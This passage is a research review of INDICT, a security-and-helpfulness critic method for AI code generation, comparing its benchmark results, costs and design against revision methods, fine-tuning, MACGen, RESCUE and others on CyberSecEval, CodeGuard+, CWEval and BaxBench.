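The first version of the paper, from July 2024, compared INDICT mainly with models working alone. Le and colleagues later added a comparison with six other methods for revising code or dividing the work between agents. All used GPT-4o-mini, with up to three rounds of revision, and were tested on a random 20% of CyberSecEval's first version. Since most of these methods were not designed for security, they also ran each one with extra instructions to consider both security and helpfulness. Each cell gives safety, then helpfulness relative to direct generation.

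| Method | Original | With extra instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct generation | 78.2 / 50.0 | not reported |
| Self-debug | 80.0 / 52.7 | 79.7 / 53.9 |
| Self-correct | 80.7 / 59.7 | 86.7 / 68.5 |
| Self-repair | 83.7 / 69.6 | 86.6 / 70.9 |
| Reflexion | 83.3 / 68.5 | 86.9 / 69.6 |
| Self-collaboration | 78.7 / 52.3 | 79.1 / 66.2 |
| CAMEL | 81.6 / 63.7 | 82.6 / 70.2 |
| INDICT | 90.9 / 81.4 | not applicable |

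Le and colleagues had doubted that a few security instructions would be enough for systems like CAMEL, and they were right about CAMEL, whose safety score rose by only one point. But the instructions helped Self-correct much more, raising its safety score by 6.0 points and its helpfulness score by 8.8. A fair comparison therefore has to use the improved versions, and Le and colleagues deserve credit for including them.

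INDICT beat the safest of these, Reflexion with extra instructions, by 4.0 points in safety and 11.8 in helpfulness. Given the sample size, the safety lead is probably real, though the evidence is not strong. With a single critic covering both aims, INDICT's lead shrinks to 0.4 points in safety, which could easily be chance, and 6.8 in helpfulness. Splitting the critic in two therefore accounts for nearly all of the safety lead, but more than half of the helpfulness lead must come from something else, such as the tools or the summary.

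It may also come from extra computation. Every method gets three rounds, but the rounds don't use equal resources, because each round of INDICT involves two critics, their searches and a summariser. Le and colleagues don't compare the methods with equal computation, so it's unclear how much Reflexion would have gained from the same number of model calls.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

In one experiment, the paper fine-tunes versions of CodeLlama 7B on CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers to coding tasks. The best version was trained on both good answers and pairs of better and worse ones.

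| Version of CodeLlama 7B | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct generation | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Best fine-tuned version | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| INDICT without fine-tuning | 65.3 | 62.1 |
| INDICT with the best fine-tuned version | 74.9 | 72.4 |

Fine-tuning alone raised safety by 7.6 points and INDICT alone raised it by 9.0, a difference of 1.4 points that could easily be chance. Together they raised it by 18.6 points. The critics evidently caught problems that fine-tuning had left in place, which suggests using both methods.

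CodeUltraFeedback teaches general coding preferences, however, so this experiment can't show how INDICT compares with security training such as SafeCoder. Le and colleagues call INDICT more affordable because it needs no training or labelled data. But a developer pays for fine-tuning once, whereas INDICT takes three to four times as long on every request, so fine-tuning could well be cheaper for a heavily used coding assistant.

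## Reception and independent tests, 2024 to 2026

Le and colleagues released INDICT's code with the first preprint in mid-2024 and presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS on 11 December. Two university teams have since compared INDICT with their own methods and tested whether the generated programs work, which the 2024 evaluation did not test. One team found that INDICT breaks so many programs that fewer end up both working and secure than without it. The other found a net benefit, which was largest on whole applications.

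### Short programs: CodeGuard+

The less favourable test comes from Purdue University. In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) present a method that looks up security guidelines and examples of secure code and adds them to the prompt. They compared it with five other methods, including INDICT. Their main benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 94 security-sensitive tasks in Python, C and C++, and checks every program for correctness with unit tests and for security with CodeQL. They ran INDICT for three rounds with all four of its tools and generated 100 programs per task. Each cell gives the percentage for direct generation, then for INDICT.

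| Base model | Secure | Passes unit tests | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 65.1 → 72.3 | 86.8 → 62.5 | 59.7 → 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.3 → 84.1 | 83.3 → 48.5 | 51.2 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 66.0 → 84.4 | 88.3 → 48.1 | 59.3 → 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 → 79.8 | 82.8 → 19.8 | 53.7 → 16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.9 → 85.5 | 80.7 → 36.8 | 58.2 → 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.4 → 85.6 | 87.4 → 32.4 | 64.6 → 29.6 |

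INDICT made the code of all six models more secure, by 15.9 points on average. But functional correctness fell by 43.5 points and the joint score by 23.0. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of programs that passed the security check but failed the unit tests rose from 11% to 54%.

Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, describe a CodeGuard+ task that shows how this can happen. A C program must take the name of a directory and list its contents with the `ls` command. Google's Gemma 4 31B pasted the name into a command and gave it to the system's command shell. If someone enters `photos; rm notes.txt`, that program lists the photos and then deletes the notes. Here is how that approach compares with two hypothetical alternatives:

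| What the program does | Lists the directory | Secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pastes the name into a shell command | Yes | No |
| Reads the name, then exits | No | Yes |
| Passes the name to `ls` without using a shell | Yes | Yes |

Only the last one counts towards the joint score.

Most of INDICT's failures were probably less extreme than a program that does nothing. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) describe a subtler failure by a retrieval method in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. The generated function was meant to store a user's value in a web header. It correctly blocked line breaks, which an attacker could use to add headers, but it also rejected valid lists of languages, such as American English followed by general English. A safety critic could easily push an actor to validate input too strictly in the same way.

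Shi and Zhang don't report how many of INDICT's failures were near misses. Their joint score gives no credit for these, whereas Dai and colleagues propose a score that does:

```
score = s × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here s is 1 if the program is secure and 0 otherwise, p is the share of unit tests it passes, and e is about 2.718. A secure program that passes four of its five tests scores 0.71 instead of 0. INDICT might look less harmful on this measure, though direct generation would also gain partial credit.

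Among programs that passed their tests, the share that were secure rose for all six models, by 10 to 25 points, so broken programs don't fully explain the security improvement. This share, calculated by dividing the joint score by the share of programs that passed, rose from 72% to 85% with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the increase may have occurred because INDICT broke more programs on the tasks that are hardest to secure, leaving fewer of those tasks among the working programs. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code.

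INDICT also scores poorly in Gadey and colleagues' comparison, but they reprinted Shi and Zhang's figures for it, so this isn't a third test. They did run direct generation themselves with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and got a joint score of 61.3, close to Shi and Zhang's 59.3. This suggests that the benchmark gives fairly repeatable results, but it doesn't show how well Shi and Zhang set up INDICT.

### Attacks on running code: CWEval and BaxBench

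The more favourable results come from *MACGEN*, by a South Korean team (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its method, MACGen, divides the work among a planner, a security adviser, a code generator and a reviewer. The team compared MACGen with INDICT and several other methods on two benchmarks that test security by attacking the running code.

CWEval, from Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in C, C++, Python, JavaScript and Go. Each task has ordinary tests and tests designed to trigger one weakness. Yu and colleagues ran INDICT for three rounds, with one exchange between the critics in each, and took one answer per task.

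| Base model | Functional correctness, direct → INDICT | Joint score, direct → INDICT | Joint score, MACGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 → 62.2 | 50.4 → 56.3 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.5 → 56.3 | 46.2 → 48.7 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 → 79.0 | 51.3 → 64.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0 → 65.5 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 65.5 → 55.5 | 34.5 → 35.3 | 52.1 |
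| Qwen3 8B | 42.9 → 50.4 | 26.1 → 30.3 | 43.7 |

INDICT again broke working programs, lowering functional correctness by 9.2 points on average. This time security improved enough to raise the joint score for every model, but the DeepSeek model gained only one task (0.84 points) and GPT-4o-mini three. Only the two Gemini models showed large gains, of 16 and 19 tasks.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o three attempts at each task, with more randomness in its answers. It produced at least one working and secure program for 52.9% of tasks with direct generation and 70.6% with INDICT, a much wider gap than with one attempt. Direct generation apparently repeats the same mistakes more often than INDICT does. A developer would benefit only if they could identify a working and secure program among the three.

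These base models are no longer current, and much higher scores are possible. Al Mamun and Uddin's method reached a joint score of 92.1 on CWEval with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

BaxBench is closer to professional programming. The model has to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The 392 tasks cover 28 kinds of application, each in 14 frameworks. The benchmark starts each application, sends it requests to check that it works, and then attacks it with exploits written by experts.

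| Base model | Functional correctness, direct → INDICT | Joint score, direct → INDICT | MACGen, functional / joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 → 49.7 | 21.2 → 30.4 | 49.7 / 31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 → 32.1 | 10.8 → 18.4 | 29.6 / 21.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 35.7 → 48.5 | 62.5 / 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2 → 79.3 | 42.4 → 59.7 | 79.3 / 61.2 |

On this benchmark, INDICT improved both measures for all four models. MACGen's joint score was only 0.8 to 3.6 points higher, and INDICT matched or beat it on functional correctness every time. Yu and colleagues had no reason to favour a rival method, so this is the best independent evidence for INDICT.

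The critics seem to have helped older and newer models in different ways. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 46% to 61% with GPT-4o and from 39% to 57% with GPT-4o-mini. It barely changed with Claude Sonnet 5, from 73% to 75%, and fell from 79% to 73% with GPT-5.1. The two newer models gained mainly because more of their applications worked. Those extra applications may have been harder to secure, so the fall for GPT-5.1 doesn't necessarily mean the critics made its code less secure.

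It is also unclear how much of the Claude Sonnet 5 result depends on critics. CodeGuarder, which adds security knowledge to the prompt and has no critics, reached a joint score of 58.9 with that model, three tasks behind INDICT. With GPT-5.1, INDICT's lead was much larger, at 9.4 points.

Yu and colleagues ran another test, similar to the 2024 evaluation. They used 150 tasks without unit tests and counted a program as insecure if either CodeQL or the Insecure Code Detector flagged it. INDICT improved security by 8 to 11 points for four models and made no real difference for the fifth. GPT-4o-mini gained 11.2 points, close to the 12.7 that Le and colleagues reported for the same model on CyberSecEval. MACGen scored between 70 and 81, well above INDICT's 52 to 61.

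### Why the two teams disagree

GPT-4o-mini is the only model that both teams tested, so it allows the closest comparison.

| Benchmark | Functional correctness | Joint score | Secure share of working programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGuard+ | 80.7 → 36.8 | 58.2 → 31.1 | 72% → 85% |
| CWEval | 76.5 → 56.3 | 46.2 → 48.7 | 60% → 87% |
| BaxBench | 27.6 → 32.1 | 10.8 → 18.4 | 39% → 57% |

The teams disagree mostly about how many programs INDICT breaks. They differ little on security, since about 86% of the working code was secure with INDICT on both sets of short programs. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because it remains when the model is the same. Neither team ran an experiment to explain it, so the following explanations are conjecture.

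INDICT may help when there are many mistakes to fix and do harm when there are few, but this doesn't explain all the results. It fits those on CodeGuard+ and BaxBench. Direct generation passed the tests on more than 80% of CodeGuard+ programs, so revision could break more programs than it could fix, whereas on BaxBench direct generation failed on 42% to 72% of tasks. Qwen3 8B also fits the pattern, as the weakest model on CWEval and the only one there whose functional correctness improved. But when Shi and Zhang ran INDICT on BigCodeBench, a set of general programming tasks, it lowered the pass rate by 21 points on average, even though direct generation had passed only 36% to 62% of the tasks.

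The format of the tasks may matter more. A CodeGuard+ task supplies the beginning of a program for the model to complete, and a revision that changes a function's name or inputs can fail the unit tests even if its logic is sound. The chat-model version of Shi and Zhang's prompt for their own method forbids changes to the supplied code, but they don't report whether INDICT's actor received the same instruction. If it didn't, that could explain many of the failures. A BaxBench application, by contrast, can be organised internally in many ways, as long as it responds correctly to requests.

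Strict tests can reject reasonable code. In one CWEval task, MACGen replaced an insecure password function with bcrypt, which is widely accepted as secure, but the test allowed only two other options. In one example, INDICT's critics led the actor to replace the MD5 hash that the user had asked for, so INDICT may well fail some tests in a similar way.

A security critic may raise more objections to some kinds of program than to others. In Shi and Zhang's setup, INDICT lowered scores by only 2.5 points on average on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of general programming problems. DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.7 points there and 55.0 on CodeGuard+.

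The studies may also differ in the feedback their critics received from running the code. In Le and colleagues' experiments, criticism after execution especially improved helpfulness. Neither Shi and Zhang nor Yu and colleagues report whether their critics received error messages or test results. A complete web application may produce more informative errors than a short function, which would favour INDICT on BaxBench.

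Finally, one team may have implemented INDICT badly. Neither team says whether it used Salesforce's code, although Yu and colleagues used the official code for RESCUE. The two teams got similar results for RESCUE itself. With GPT-4o-mini on CWEval, it raised the joint score by 4.9 points in Shi and Zhang's test, which covered only some of the languages, and by 5.0 in Yu and colleagues'. Shi and Zhang left INDICT out of that test, so it is unclear whether their version would also have done unusually badly on CWEval.

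Each team was promoting a rival method and had little incentive to make INDICT perform well. A poor setup is also more likely to hurt a method's results than to improve them. Both are reasons to trust the good BaxBench results somewhat more than the very bad CodeGuard+ ones.

### Do the critics drift from their roles?

Yu and colleagues argue that INDICT has a basic design flaw. Its critics read each other's comments, so they can start to repeat each other instead of keeping to their own roles.

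In the example, a program extracts files to a chosen location. To make the destination safe, the program calls a function that resolves file paths. The destination doesn't exist yet, so the function returns nothing and the program loses the path it needs. The functionality critic should have noticed this bug, but after reading the security critic's comments, it also wrote about security and missed it.

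INDICT is exposed to this risk because its helpfulness critic always runs after the safety critic and receives its comments as input. Drift isn't inevitable, though. In the Gravatar example, the helpfulness critic received an objection to MD5 but still listed MD5 hashing among the features the user wanted.

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues built a version of MACGen in which the agents share their full working context. Normally, each agent receives only a short output from the earlier stages, such as a plan or a list of guidelines.

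| Benchmark and model | MACGen, joint score | MACGen with shared context | INDICT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 70.6 | 68.9 | 56.3 |
| CWEval, GPT-4o-mini | 66.4 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 31.1 | 22.4 | 30.4 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o-mini | 21.9 | 19.6 | 18.4 |

The shared version of MACGen, whose agents receive all the earlier reasoning and rough notes, did worse than the original in all four cases, and much worse in two. That supports MACGen's design but is weak evidence about INDICT, because INDICT condenses the critics' exchanges. The shared version's reviewer also checks functionality and security in one continuous session instead of two separate ones. The losses could therefore come from long, cluttered prompts rather than from critics influencing each other. With GPT-4o on BaxBench, INDICT scored 7.9 points higher than the shared version, so letting critics read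 each other's comments doesn't have to be that damaging.

Yu and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be INDICT itself with critics that can't see each other's comments.

### Running cost

Le and colleagues estimated that INDICT takes three to four times as long as direct generation. Yu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 25 Python tasks from CWEval, and their measurements suggest that it can be far slower than that.

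| Method | Tokens, all 25 tasks | Cost, all 25 tasks | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INDICT | 1.41 million | $4.68 | 213 seconds |
| MACGen | 0.22 million | $0.91 | 28 seconds |
| CodeGuarder | 0.12 million | $0.42 | 9 seconds |
| RESCUE | 0.04 million | $0.23 | 7 seconds |

INDICT used about 56,000 tokens per task, at a cost of 19 cents. Most of them were input tokens, presumably because the model has to reread the task and the latest code for every critique, summary and revision.

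The table doesn't include direct generation, but a direct answer should take less than RESCUE's 7 seconds, because RESCUE has the model write a complete draft before looking anything up. That would make INDICT at least 30 times slower than direct generation. Web searches and calls to a commercial model may explain some of the difference from the estimate by Le and colleagues, who ran most of their models themselves.

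A million INDICT requests would cost about $187,000, or about 19 cents each, which weakens Le and colleagues' argument that INDICT is more affordable than fine-tuning. MACGen doesn't need fine-tuning either, and it cost about a fifth as much as INDICT on these tasks.
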